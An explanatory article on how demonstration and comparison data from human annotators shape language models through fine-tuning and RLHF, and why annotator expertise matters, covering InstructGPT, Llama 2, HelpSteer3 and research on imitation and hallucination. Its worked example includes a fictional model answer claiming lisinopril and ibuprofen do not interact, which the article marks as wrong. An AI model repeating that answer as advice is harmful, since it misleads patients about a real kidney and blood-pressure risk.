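# Demonstration data and comparison data in training language models, and why annotator expertise matters

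## The two kinds of human data behind a language model

People produce two main kinds of data to turn a language model into an assistant: demonstration data and comparison data. A demonstration is a prompt (the text a user types) paired with a response that a person has written or edited for the model to imitate. A comparison is a person's judgement that one model response to a prompt is better than another. Developers pay annotators, whom some papers call labelers, raters or contractors, to produce both. The finished model learns patterns from this data, including mistakes, so it matters whether the annotators understand the subjects they write about and judge.

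### What pretraining leaves undone

Annotators contribute after pretraining, in which a developer trains a model on a huge body of text, much of it from the web, to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the result a base model. A base model continues text. On the web, more questions or multiple-choice options often follow a question, so the most likely continuation may not be an answer.

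*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives two examples from GPT-3, OpenAI's base model of the time. When asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels in time to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced three more writing assignments and no story. When asked what a list named C was for in a short program, it produced four multiple-choice options labelled A to D. The researchers chose these prompts to make a point, and GPT-3 did answer the question about the program roughly half the time.

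Researchers call the model a policy, a term from reinforcement learning. Given a prompt, the policy assigns a probability to every possible next token, and so to every possible response. Training an assistant shifts those probabilities, and the two kinds of human data shift them in different ways.

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer trains the model directly on demonstrations. The task is the same as in pretraining, but the model now predicts the words an annotator wrote after a prompt, and each pass makes such words more probable.

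A comparison records which of two responses an annotator preferred, but it doesn't provide an ideal response to copy. The developer therefore uses comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any response a single score. It is trained so that the gap between two scores predicts which response an annotator would prefer. In the reinforcement learning step that follows, the language model being trained, called the policy, writes responses to new prompts. The reward model scores them in place of human annotators, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more probable. No person reads the responses in this step. The whole process, from comparisons to policy, is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

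### The InstructGPT procedure

The method developed over five years. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) trained simulated robots and Atari-playing programs on the choices of non-experts, who watched pairs of clips one or two seconds long and picked the better one. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to a pretrained language model, using annotators who picked the best of four texts. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) used it to train models to summarize Reddit posts, and annotators preferred the models' summaries to those the posters had written.

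Christiano and colleagues used comparisons to train behaviour that people can recognise but cannot demonstrate, such as the movements of a robot with many joints and a body very unlike a human's. Anyone can see which of two simulated robots came closer to a backflip. The same reasoning applies to language only to the extent that annotators can tell which of two responses is better, and that gets harder when the responses concern pharmacology or tax law.

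Ouyang and colleagues joined demonstrations and comparisons into one procedure, which became the template for later assistants. They called the resulting models InstructGPT.

1. Annotators wrote responses to prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on them.
2. Annotators ranked between four and nine model responses to each prompt, and the researchers trained a reward model on the rankings.
3. The researchers trained the fine-tuned model by reinforcement learning to raise its reward-model score, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model that came out of step 1.

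Each step had its own set of training prompts. Some came from the annotators and the rest from customers trying out earlier versions of the model.

| Step | Training prompts | From annotators | From customers | What annotators added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 12,725 | 11,295 | 1,430 | One response per prompt |
| Reward model | 33,207 | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of 4 to 9 responses |
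| Reinforcement learning | 31,144 | none | 31,144 | Nothing |

The first count overstates the amount of separate writing, because the researchers made several training items from a single annotator instruction by varying the examples that went with it. The second count understates the number of comparisons. A ranking of four responses contains six pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, so 33,207 prompts yield between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs.

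About 40 contractors did the annotating, and their work had a large effect for its size. Annotators preferred responses from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 was given a few worked examples before the prompt. The reinforcement-learning stage of the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2% of the computation used to pretrain GPT-3.

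The figures of 85% and 71% measure annotators' preferences. Ouyang and colleagues also recruited a second group of annotators who had produced no training data. This group's preferences were much the same, which rules out a model fitted only to the quirks of 40 people, but both groups could still miss the same errors. Ziegler and colleagues had already warned that a good result with annotators like those who supplied the training data shows that the model fits their judgements, but not whether those judgements capture what the developer cares about.

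### Human data beside model-written data and automatic checks

RLHF is still a standard part of post-training, the stage after pretraining, but post-training now also uses two sources of training signal that need far less human labour. One is automatic checking. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program replaces the reward model, for example by comparing the final line of a mathematical solution with the known result or by running tests on a piece of code. Most requests for advice can't be checked this way, but *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) credits the method with substantial recent gains on hard reasoning tasks.

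The other source is text and judgements from language models. According to *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), such synthetic data is especially well established in post-training, where human annotation is slow or costly. Some developers now commission no annotation at all. The training recipe in *Rufus-Air* (2026) takes its rewards from an existing open reward model. It trains on the prompts from one well-known public collection of human comparisons, but not on the verdicts.

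In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) tested whether human or model-made comparisons are the better use of a fixed budget. They put the cost at about $1.30 for a human comparison and one to two cents for one made and judged by models, then trained three open models of seven to eight billion parameters on the data each budget could buy. Up to $1,000, model-made data did at least as well as human data. At $13,000, the best human dataset overtook the model-made data on general helpfulness for two of the three models, but it never caught up on summaries. Mixing the two kinds of data did not help.

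The result is strong, but it covers only everyday conversation and summaries of Reddit posts, which a careful reader can judge without special training. The $1.30 figure is based on what an earlier project paid crowd workers. A language model did the final scoring, though it agreed with two of the researchers about as often as they agreed with each other. The experiment did not measure what a comparison by a pharmacist or an engineer would be worth.

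Large developers still buy human judgements. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for its model Claude Opus 5 reports that the company engages workers through outside platforms for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for the same model lists synthetic text alongside preference data for reinforcement learning. If programs grade the checkable tasks and models make the easy judgements, the questions left for people are probably those where knowledge of a field matters most.

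### An example: lisinopril and ibuprofen

Suppose a user writes, "I take lisinopril for my blood pressure and I've hurt my back. Is it safe to take ibuprofen for a week?" The user and the answers below are fictional, but the medical facts come from drug labels.

Ibuprofen is a non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drug (NSAID). The prescribing label for lisinopril, here RemedyRepack's *LISINOPRIL tablets, for oral use* (2026), lists two problems with combining NSAIDs and lisinopril. NSAIDs may weaken lisinopril's effect on blood pressure. They may also harm the kidneys, up to acute kidney failure, in patients who are elderly, who are short of fluid (as people on a diuretic, or "water pill", can be) or whose kidneys already work poorly. The harm is usually reversible. The label does not forbid the combination, but it advises doctors to monitor kidney function in patients who take both drugs. The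 FDA's *Ibuprofen Drug Facts Label*, the US regulator's text for the over-the-counter packet, directs people with high blood pressure to ask a doctor before use and sets a limit of ten days unless a doctor advises otherwise.

An annotator who knows this might write the following demonstration:

> Check with your doctor or pharmacist before you start. Ibuprofen can make lisinopril work less well, and together the two can harm the kidneys. The risk is higher if you are older, dehydrated, take a water pill or have kidney disease. If your doctor is happy with a week of it, use the smallest dose that helps, and ask whether you need a kidney test or whether another painkiller would suit you better.

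For a comparison, the annotator writes nothing and reads two responses from the model.

> **Answer A.** Yes, a week is fine. Lisinopril works on blood pressure and ibuprofen works on pain, so the two don't affect each other. Take it with food if it upsets your stomach, and stay within the ten-day limit on the packet.

> **Answer B.** Possibly, but it's safest to ask a pharmacist or your doctor first. Ibuprofen can make lisinopril less effective, and in some people the combination strains the kidneys. Are you over 60, do you take a water pill, or have you ever had kidney trouble?

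Answer B is better. Answer A is wrong on the point that matters, but its advice about food and its ten-day limit are correct, and an annotator who checked only the directions on the packet would find both confirmed there. An annotator who has only heard that the drugs interact might make the opposite mistake and write a demonstration that forbids the combination outright, which is stricter than the label.

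Training uses the two items differently. Supervised fine-tuning makes the model more likely to reproduce the demonstration's wording and its general manner, including the referral, the named risks and the conditions. A vote for B trains the reward model to score responses like B above responses like A, and the policy then moves towards whatever the reward model scores highly.

### Three ways an annotator can fail

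If an annotator picks Answer A instead, the dataset records that A was preferred to B but not why. Distinguishing the possible reasons is useful because they call for different remedies.

The annotator may not know the subject. Answer A is fluent and gives a plausible mechanism, and only someone who already knows about the interaction can tell that the mechanism is false. Ouyang and colleagues generally told their annotators to skip items that needed expertise they lacked. That works when annotators notice they lack it, as they do when a prompt is in a language they can't read. Some annotators still used a translation service for simple instructions in those languages. But a question about a common painkiller seems to need only everyday knowledge, so an annotator may see no reason to skip it.

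An annotator who knows the subject may still misunderstand the instructions. The InstructGPT researchers asked annotators to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when labelling training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. A pharmacist following the training instructions could take "helpful" to mean a direct yes or no, and choose A while knowing that it is wrong. Stiennon and colleagues describe an actual misunderstanding in the earlier summarisation work, where annotators approved of summaries that the researchers thought fairly poor, because the two groups had different ideas of quality. Their own project used detailed instructions, a shared chat room and regular feedback, and its annotators agreed with researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another.

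An annotator may also make little effort and pick the shorter answer, or the first, without reading either closely. The early papers offer only a mild example. The summarising models of Ziegler and colleagues mostly copied whole sentences from the source, and the researchers suspected that some annotators had used copying as a quick test of accuracy. The researchers had also never told annotators to penalise copying, so the instructions may have contributed. A second annotator can expose carelessness, but most of the InstructGPT comparisons had only one annotator each because of cost.

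When Christiano and colleagues fitted their reward model, they assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random. This allows for careless clicks, but not for an annotator who sincerely believes Answer A and will therefore make the same wrong choice on the next question about painkillers and blood pressure.

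## How demonstrations are written and what a model learns by copying them

An annotator who believes something false about painkillers may write it into a demonstration. Whether the finished model repeats the falsehood depends partly on what other annotators wrote for similar prompts and partly on what the model learned in pretraining.

### From prompt to finished answer

A demonstration starts with a prompt. For the first InstructGPT models, Ouyang and colleagues needed annotators to write the prompts, because users of the original GPT-3 rarely typed instructions. For "plain" prompts, annotators made up any tasks they liked, as long as the tasks varied. For "few-shot" prompts, they wrote an instruction with several example questions and answers. For "user-based" prompts, they wrote prompts based on uses that prospective customers had described when joining the waiting list for OpenAI's models.

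People then sent real requests to those first models through an online test page. The researchers collected these prompts, dropped any that shared a long opening with another prompt, took no more than 200 from any one user and filtered personal information out of the training set. Among the customer prompts that went into the comparison data, about 46% asked for new text, such as a story, and 12% were open questions. This mix affects how much an annotator needs to know, because many different stories about a bear at the beach would be acceptable, while a question about a drug interaction has a specific answer that the annotator may not know.

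Next, the annotator works out what the user wants. Ouyang and colleagues told annotators to infer the user's intention, to consider truthfulness and possible harm even where the prompt mentioned neither, and to skip prompts whose task was very unclear. They acknowledged that an annotator who sees only the prompt can misread the person who wrote it. The user in the lisinopril example asks a yes-or-no question, but presumably cares more about avoiding harm than about getting a short answer. If annotators skip unclear prompts, the training data probably contains few demonstrations of how to handle them, such as by asking a clarifying question.

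For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's family of openly released models, annotators wrote both the prompts and the answers. One annotator asked for a poem to help memorise the first ten elements of the periodic table and answered with ten lines of verse. Another asked for a brutal "roast" full of swearing and wrote a polite refusal that offered constructive feedback instead. The poem has to get the chemistry right, while the refusal reflects a choice about how an assistant should behave. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce both in the same way.

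The last step is to review the demonstrations. Meta's researchers found that data from different annotation platforms and vendors produced markedly different models, and concluded that developers need to check demonstrations even when they buy them from a specialist vendor.

### Why Meta stopped at 27,540 demonstrations

Meta's researchers began with public collections of instructions and answers. They later replaced millions of those examples with far fewer from their own vendors, and the model's results improved notably. They stopped after collecting 27,540 demonstrations.

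The researchers stopped collecting demonstrations because, in a check of 180 examples, the fine-tuned model's answers were often about as good as the annotators'. If a model can already write what an annotator would write, it learns little from another handwritten answer, but it may still learn something from a judgement between two of its own answers. The researchers therefore moved annotators to comparisons and eventually collected about 1.4 million, roughly 50 for every demonstration.

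The check was small, and the researchers published no scores from it. They judged the answers by reading them, so they could have missed plausible errors in either set. The result is a good reason to stop paying for ordinary handwritten answers, but a weaker reason to stop paying specialists, because a general reader can't easily tell a specialist's answer from a fluent imitation.

### What professionals and models write now

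Developers have since begun to pay for much longer pieces of professional work. 凤凰网's feature *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026) draws on interviews with more than 30 data workers, several of them at the training-data company Mercor. On one Mercor project, several hundred people wrote questions that a user might ask, an ideal answer to each, and a rubric, which is a detailed list of what makes an answer ideal. Each task took hours, and other workers then reviewed the result.

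Some workers also write out every step they took to reach the ideal answer, in the style of a chatbot's written reasoning. Others simulate whole projects. Mercor puts lawyers, teachers, bankers or consultants into teams, gives each team its own email, calendar and chat accounts, and asks it to produce a hundred or more files about one business problem, such as whether a fictional mining company should start running data centres. A new team then looks for tasks in those files that a model fails at and writes ideal answers for them.

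The InstructGPT annotators mostly recorded finished answers, while these projects also record the work that leads to one. The workers didn't know which company would use their writing or for what, so the interviews are better evidence of what professionals write than of how developers train on it. A developer could train a model to imitate an ideal answer, or use the answer only as a reference for grading the model's own attempts.

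An annotator can also make a demonstration by correcting a model's draft. This saves writing, but it changes the task from recalling the correct answer to finding errors in the draft. An annotator who has never heard of the interaction in the lisinopril example might improve the style of Answer A and leave its false claim in place.

Models write many demonstrations without any human editing. Researchers call it distillation when a developer fine-tunes one model on the answers of another, usually larger, model. *Skill-Aware Data Selection and Fine-Tuning for Data-Efficient Reasoning Distillation* (2026), for example, applies it to reasoning problems. Data companies sell human expertise, so they forbid annotators to use chatbots, but 凤凰网 found that some annotators use them anyway under time pressure.

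### The behaviour-cloning loss

Whoever writes the demonstrations, supervised fine-tuning uses them in the same way. It is a form of behaviour cloning, which means training a policy to reproduce what demonstrators did. Take a prompt x and a demonstrated answer made up of the words y₁ to yₙ (strictly, tokens). The loss, which is the number that training tries to make small, is

loss = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)]

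For each word the annotator wrote, p is the probability the model gives that word based on the prompt and the annotator's earlier words. A word with a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and a word with a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6. Training adjusts the model to reduce the total loss over all demonstrations. Meta's researchers included only the words of the answer in the loss and went through their dataset twice.

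The formula does not depend on whether the answer is true, and it weights every word equally. In the sentence "Ibuprofen can make lisinopril work less well", the medical fact depends on the word "less", but "less" gets the same weight as "can". Because a demonstration contains only the answer the annotator chose, the loss contains no information about which other answers would have been harmless and which dangerous.

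When demonstrators disagree, the loss is lowest if the model reproduces their disagreement. Suppose many annotators answer the same question with one word, and a fraction q of them give the right one. If the model gives the right word probability p and the wrong word 1 − p, the average loss is

−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

The average loss is smallest where its slope is zero. This happens when q/p = (1 − q)/(1 − p), which means that p, the probability the model gives the right word, equals q, the share of annotators who wrote it. If 80% of annotators are right, a model that gives the right word a probability of 0.8 has an average loss of 0.50. Models that give it 0.95 and 0.99 have losses of 0.64 and 0.93. The more accurate models have higher losses because they give too little probability to the mistake that 20% of annotators made.

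The same holds for any number of possible answers. The average loss is the sum of two terms. The first is the entropy of the demonstrators' answers, which measures how varied they are and which training can't change. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the demonstrators'. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two sets of probabilities match, so with unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model, the loss is lowest when the model gives each answer as often as the demonstrators do.

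Real training only approximates this. Most prompts have a single demonstration, so the model has to combine answers to similar prompts. Developers also don't always aim for the lowest loss. Ouyang and colleagues went through their demonstrations 16 times, although the loss on held-out demonstrations began to rise after the first pass. They continued because the reward model kept scoring the answers higher and annotators increasingly preferred them, even though the model was getting worse at predicting an annotator's exact words.

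### When a model can do better than its demonstrators

A developer can also change how the finished model chooses among possible answers, usually by setting the temperature, T. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and then rescales the results to add up to one. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and lower temperatures favour the likelier answers. At a temperature close to zero, the model picks the likeliest answer almost every time.

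At a temperature of 0.5, the software squares the probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1. If 80% of demonstrators are right and the rest share one wrong answer, the model is right 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04), or about 94%, of the time. If only 40% are right and the other 60% share one wrong answer, the model's accuracy falls to 0.16/(0.16 + 0.36), or about 31%. If that 60% is instead split evenly among six wrong answers, the right answer is the most common one, and the model's accuracy rises to 0.16/(0.16 + 0.06), or about 73%.

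| What the demonstrators answered | Model right at temperature 1 | Model right at temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% right, 20% share one wrong answer | 80% | 94% |
| 40% right, 60% share one wrong answer | 40% | 31% |
| 40% right, six wrong answers at 10% each | 40% | 73% |

Sampling at a low temperature works like taking a majority vote among the people who wrote the demonstrations. It helps when they make different mistakes and hurts when most of them make the same one.

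Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, worked out when such a vote lets a model outperform everyone it learned from. They assumed that all demonstrators answer the same mix of questions. At a temperature of 1, the model's expected score is then the average of the demonstrators' scores, so it can't exceed the best demonstrator's. Only a lower temperature can lift the model above that person, and only if its most likely answers are better than theirs on the whole.

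They tested this on chess, where ratings measure skill well. Each of their models learned to predict the next move from records of online games between players below a certain rating. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at around 1500. Most of the gain came from a few positions. For the first of these models, the low temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about two percentage points on average, but by more than five in some positions. This fits the idea that weaker players often move sensibly and then blunder at a critical moment, each in their own way.

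A third model, trained on games by players rated up to 1500, did not surpass those players. The researchers' explanation is that stronger players' moves vary less, so a vote among them removes fewer errors. They did find less variety in that dataset, but they could measure it only in positions that many games share, and they compared just three datasets, so the explanation is plausible but not established. They also stress that a vote removes mistakes but does not produce solutions that human experts could not devise.

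Annotators' writing is more like statements of fact than chess moves. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2, a small early language model, on paragraphs that a hundred simulated experts produced about invented people and places. In one setting, each expert had only 20% of the facts right, but their errors were random and independent, so the model still answered more than 80% of questions correctly at temperature zero.

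Abreu and colleagues point out that people's errors are rarely so independent, because non-experts often share misconceptions. They therefore ran another experiment in which each simulated expert knew certain topics and tended to write about those. With enough experts who kept closely to what they knew, the model became highly accurate, even though each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts. The researchers' condition is that, for two experts a and b, the average of (rₐ − r_b) × (gₐ − g_b) over all questions must be positive, where r is how well an expert answers a question and g is the probability that the expert is the one who answered it. In other words, the expert who is more likely to answer a question should also tend to answer it better.

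Annotators who skip questions beyond their expertise bring a dataset closer to this condition, but only when they realize they don't know enough to answer. If most of them answer the ibuprofen question believing that a blood-pressure drug and a painkiller can't affect each other, the majority answer will be false, and a low temperature will make the model give it more often. A single pharmacist among them would be in the minority, but could correct the data by answering the drug questions instead of the others.

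### How one error leads to others

In behaviour cloning, the model learns to predict each word using the annotator's earlier words as context. When the trained model writes an answer, the context contains its own earlier words instead, including any mistakes. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, analysed this problem for policies that act step by step, such as a program that learns to drive by copying a driver.

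If a model has a 1% chance of an error at each step, it will complete 100 steps without an error about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). This assumes the chance stays at 1%, but after an error the model may face a situation that no demonstrator encountered and do much worse. In the worst case, one error causes every later step to fail. Doubling the task's length then doubles the number of steps where the first error can occur and roughly doubles the number of later steps it can affect, which is why Ross and Bagnell's bound on the learner's extra losses grows with the square of the task's length.

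Answer A in the lisinopril example begins, "Yes, a week is fine." A reassuring reason is more likely to come next than a warning about kidney damage, because people who write such an opening usually go on to support it. A careful annotator never writes that opening, so their demonstrations don't show how to recover from it.

Later work suggests that the worst case is not the usual one. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) reports excellent results from plain behaviour cloning on standard tests, though it attributes them to tests too simple to make errors build up as they do in real robotics. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) offers a theoretical reason for optimism. It considers training with the logarithmic loss given above, on n demonstrations, and proves that

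D² ≤ 2 log(N/δ) / n

where D is a measure of the distance between the learner's whole run of actions and the expert's, N is the number of policies the learner could choose from, and δ is the accepted risk that the bound fails. The number of steps doesn't appear. As long as longer tasks don't require a larger set of candidate policies, more demonstrations bring the learner closer to the expert however long the task is.

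This analysis assumes a deterministic expert, one who always does the same thing in the same situation. Annotators who disagree about painkillers don't fit that assumption. A learner that closely imitates the expert also copies the expert's mistakes. Ross and Bagnell trained the learner over several rounds, gradually shifting control from the expert to the learner, so that it practised in situations its own actions had created. Reinforcement learning gives a language model similar practice by training it on answers it has written itself.

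### How a correct demonstration can teach a model to guess

Even a flawless demonstration can do harm if its author knows more than the model. Leo Gao described this problem early on, in *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* (2021). A knowledgeable person asks few questions and writes with confidence. A model that copies this manner without the knowledge has to guess the missing facts, and will state its guesses just as confidently. When the model knows more than the annotator, it may instead learn to hold back information it has, which Gao thought less dangerous.

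In an April 2023 talk at UC Berkeley, published by Berkeley Talks as *ChatGPT developer John Schulman on making AI more truthful*, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman argued that fine-tuning can encourage a model to guess. As The Decoder reported, he attributed some hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) to a model's tendency to continue a pattern, including its own earlier mistakes, and others to wrong guesses. If the pretraining text contained the fact that *Star Wars* is science fiction, a demonstration that gives this answer teaches the model to state what it has learned. If the text never mentioned the title of the film about Han Solo, the correct answer, "Solo", teaches the model to produce a title whether or not it has learned one. An annotator usually can't tell which case applies. Schulman expected the same problem when a small model is trained on a larger model's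 answers.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested the idea on PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model not yet trained to follow instructions. They used short factual questions, such as who founded an organisation or where a place is. To find out which questions the model could answer, they asked each one 170 times, varying the worked examples before it. They classed a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer, as happened with 36% of the questions. For instance, the model's answers to where Benedict is included Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington and Texas, but never Hubbard County.

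The researchers then built fine-tuning datasets of equal size, with only correct answers but different proportions of unknown facts. They trained the model on each dataset in two ways. In one, they stopped when accuracy on a separate set of questions peaked, after 5 to 10 passes through the data. In the other, they continued for 50 passes, by which time the model had memorised the whole dataset. Finally, they tested the model on new questions, which it could answer only from what it had learned in pretraining.

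The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. When training stopped early, it had learned few of them, and removing them from the dataset made almost no difference. With long training, they clearly reduced accuracy. A model trained only on unknown facts answered 37.5% of the test questions correctly at the early stopping point and 25.8% after 50 passes. Its accuracy on questions that the original model had reliably answered correctly fell from 95.6% to 55.8%.

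Gekhman and colleagues summarised the pattern with a simple equation fitted to all their training runs:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K is the share of the dataset made up of known facts that the model had learned to reproduce, and U is the share made up of unknown facts it had learned to reproduce. The equation accounted for 86% of the variation in accuracy. The harm also extended to kinds of questions absent from the fine-tuning data, which suggests the model had learned a general habit of answering without knowing.

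*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) summarises signs other researchers have found of how hallucination spreads. When a fine-tuned model is given a question it can't answer, its reply tends to resemble the answers paired with unknown facts in the fine-tuning data. The model can also become more likely to use newly learned names where they don't belong.

Gekhman and colleagues also tried replacing the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know" in a dataset that was half unknown facts. At the early stopping point, the model trained on the original data answered every test question and got 43% right. The model trained on the changed data answered 59% of the questions and got 62% of those right. Per 100 questions, the change reduced correct answers from 43 to about 36 and wrong answers from 57 to about 22. Most people would accept that trade for questions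 about drug safety. Later training can undo the benefit. According to Vempala, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, post-training often penalises "I don't know" as heavily as an error, so a model loses nothing by guessing.

The experiment was limited to one model and answers of a few words, and it used accuracy as a stand-in for hallucination. The worst damage appeared after 50 passes over the training data, while Meta trained Llama 2 for two and OpenAI trained InstructGPT for 16. But an assistant learns many tasks at once, and the researchers warn that one stopping point may not suit them all.

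This finding is a problem for specialists who write demonstrations, because the more obscure the facts they supply, the more likely those facts are to be new to the model. The ibuprofen warning is printed on drug labels and is probably well covered in pretraining text, so a pharmacist's demonstration would mostly teach the model to mention it. A demonstration that gives a precise dose adjustment for a rare drug could instead teach the model to state precise doses even when it doesn't know them. Developers can reduce this risk by testing what the model knows before they use an expert's answers. Gekhman and colleagues note that the developers of Llama 3 matched their demonstrations to the model's pretraining knowledge.

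### Whether a thousand good demonstrations are enough

In 2023 Zhou and colleagues proposed that a model gets nearly all its knowledge and abilities from pretraining, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it the style and format of an assistant. If so, fine-tuning may need very little data. To support this, they fine-tuned a model called LIMA on 1,000 carefully chosen demonstrations and obtained a competitive assistant.

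When training Llama 2, Meta's researchers found that fewer but better demonstrations beat millions of mediocre ones, a finding they compared to LIMA's. But they judged that a high-quality result took tens of thousands of demonstrations rather than LIMA's one thousand.

The experiments of Gekhman and colleagues support the part of the claim about knowledge but count against the part about style. When the researchers fine-tuned the model only on facts that it always got right, it correctly answered 60% of the questions on which it had previously been unreliable. When they used facts that it got right only some of the time, it correctly answered 70% of them and did about as well as before on the easy ones. The choice of facts therefore affected how well the model could use what it already knew. It would hardly have mattered if demonstrations taught only style, because the format was the same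 in both cases. That format was simpler than LIMA's, and each dataset was about six times as large.

More recent work on reasoning supports this. In *Skill-Aware Data Selection and Fine-Tuning for Data-Efficient Reasoning Distillation*, training on demonstrations chosen for the skills they exercise gave better results than the same method with randomly chosen demonstrations, in two model families. A small dataset can therefore teach a model a lot, but how much depends heavily on which demonstrations it contains.

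Individual errors also matter more in a small dataset. A majority vote needs several independent answers to similar questions, but a set of 1,000 demonstrations covering every subject might contain only one about drug interactions. If its writer was wrong, no other annotator's answer can outweigh the error.

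## How annotators compare responses

Before an annotator sees a comparison, other people decide which models write the responses, what choices appear on the screen and what should count as better, and any of these decisions can change the label.

Few developers publish how they collect comparisons. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of his RLHF textbook, Lambert notes that as of 2026 no open model had been released with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it. He names Nvidia's HelpSteer datasets as the largest recent releases of human preferences. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how Nvidia collected one of them, a set of 40,476 comparisons, in enough detail to follow a comparison from the prompt to the final dataset.

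### Where the responses come from

Wang and colleagues began with prompts that real people had typed to chatbots. The general and scientific prompts came from WildChat, a collection of a million conversations, and the programming and non-English prompts came from ShareGPT, a smaller collection contributed by ChatGPT users. Many of the prompts came from the middle of a conversation. The researchers wanted no text from ChatGPT in their dataset, so they kept the users' messages and had other models write new replies to replace the chatbot's earlier ones. A user's next message might then refer to something missing from the new reply, but the researchers read about a hundred of these conversations and found the problem too rare to worry about.

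Two different models then responded to the user's last message. The researchers used 17 models that were popular in August 2024 and whose licences allowed commercial use. The smallest had 2 billion parameters and the largest 340 billion, so some pairs probably contained one strong response and one clearly weak one.

Comparisons are on-policy when the responses come from the model that the developer is training. Lambert says practitioners use the term a little loosely, to include responses from closely related models. On-policy comparisons help because a reward model learns only from the kinds of responses that annotators saw. If annotators compared only clumsy responses with obvious errors, the training data contains no choices between two polished responses that differ in a single false sentence. The reward model will still have to score polished responses once reinforcement learning has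 taught the language model to write them.

Ziegler and colleagues tested how much this matters by training two summarising models on 60,000 labels each. For the first, all the labels were for responses from the original language model. For the second, they kept collecting labels on responses from the model as it trained, and retrained the reward model 19 times. Annotators preferred the second model's summaries for 65% of news articles. For Reddit posts, the paper gives 64% in its table of results and 71% in its introduction. On a simpler task, continuing a story in a cheerful style, the two approaches did equally well. Results varied considerably between training runs, and repeating runs with human annotators was expensive, so chance may explain part of the difference.

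Continuous collection also made bad labels harder to catch. By the time the researchers identified a poor annotator, some of that person's labels might already have been used to train the reward model. They recommended collecting labels in batches instead, with each batch of responses drawn from the latest policy, and Stiennon and colleagues adopted this approach. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues took most of the responses from models trained on demonstrations and some from models already trained with reinforcement learning.

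Wang and colleagues later trained Llama 3.3 70B on the HelpSteer3 comparisons, which were not on-policy because it was not among the 17 models that generated the responses. Training still improved its results on standard tests, so on-policy comparisons are not strictly necessary. Lambert himself calls the need for them poorly documented. Anyone who trains a new model on a public dataset also uses comparisons that are not on-policy, because the responses came from older models.

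### What the annotator sees and does

The companies Scale AI and Translated supplied more than 6,400 annotators for HelpSteer3. Three to five annotators independently judged each pair of responses. Wang and colleagues' published guidelines cover the whole task, including rating each response and comparing the pair.

Annotators first decided whether to judge a pair at all. The guidelines told them to flag and skip a prompt for reasons such as containing personal data, needing information from after July 2024, or asking for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice. The question about lisinopril and ibuprofen asks for medical advice, so an annotator should have flagged it. A general question about how ibuprofen affects the kidneys could presumably have stayed. The dataset therefore contains specialists' judgements of science and code, but should contain few of personal advice that could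 hurt someone if it were wrong.

If the annotator kept the pair, they then rated each response from 1 to 5 on correctness, clarity, complexity of language, length and overall helpfulness, and explained the helpfulness rating in 50 to 250 words. After rating both responses, the annotator compared them on a scale from −3 (Response 1 is much better) to 3 (Response 2 is much better). The scale had no zero, so an annotator who thought the responses equally good still had to favour one, and the guidelines recommended favouring the shorter one. Annotators could choose a separate option, "neither response is valid", when both responses were so bad that picking a winner would be pointless.

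Annotators could search the web for free, publicly accessible sources, but they could not use language models. Wang and colleagues had seen the drawbacks of earlier datasets judged by GPT-4. Such a dataset can be no more accurate than GPT-4, which also tends to favour its own responses and those of models trained to write like it. Annotators who used a chatbot to judge responses would introduce the same problems into data labelled as human.

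Web search helps annotators check claims they already doubt, but it is less help with a false claim that looks plausible, such as the one in Answer A about lisinopril.

Finally, the annotator explained the choice in 10 to 50 words. Wang and colleagues searched these explanations for words associated with different qualities. About 49% contained a word related to correctness, such as "accurate" or "missing", compared with 62% for science prompts. About 31% contained a word related to length or detail. These counts are rough because they miss explanations that make the same point in other words.

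Written reasons can also distinguish mistakes that produce the same label. Suppose two annotators wrongly choose Answer A. One writes that it "correctly explains that the drugs don't interact", and the other that it "gives a direct answer". The first annotator doesn't know the subject, while the second may have misunderstood what the developer means by helpful. A reviewer still needs to know that the drugs interact to see that the first reason is false.

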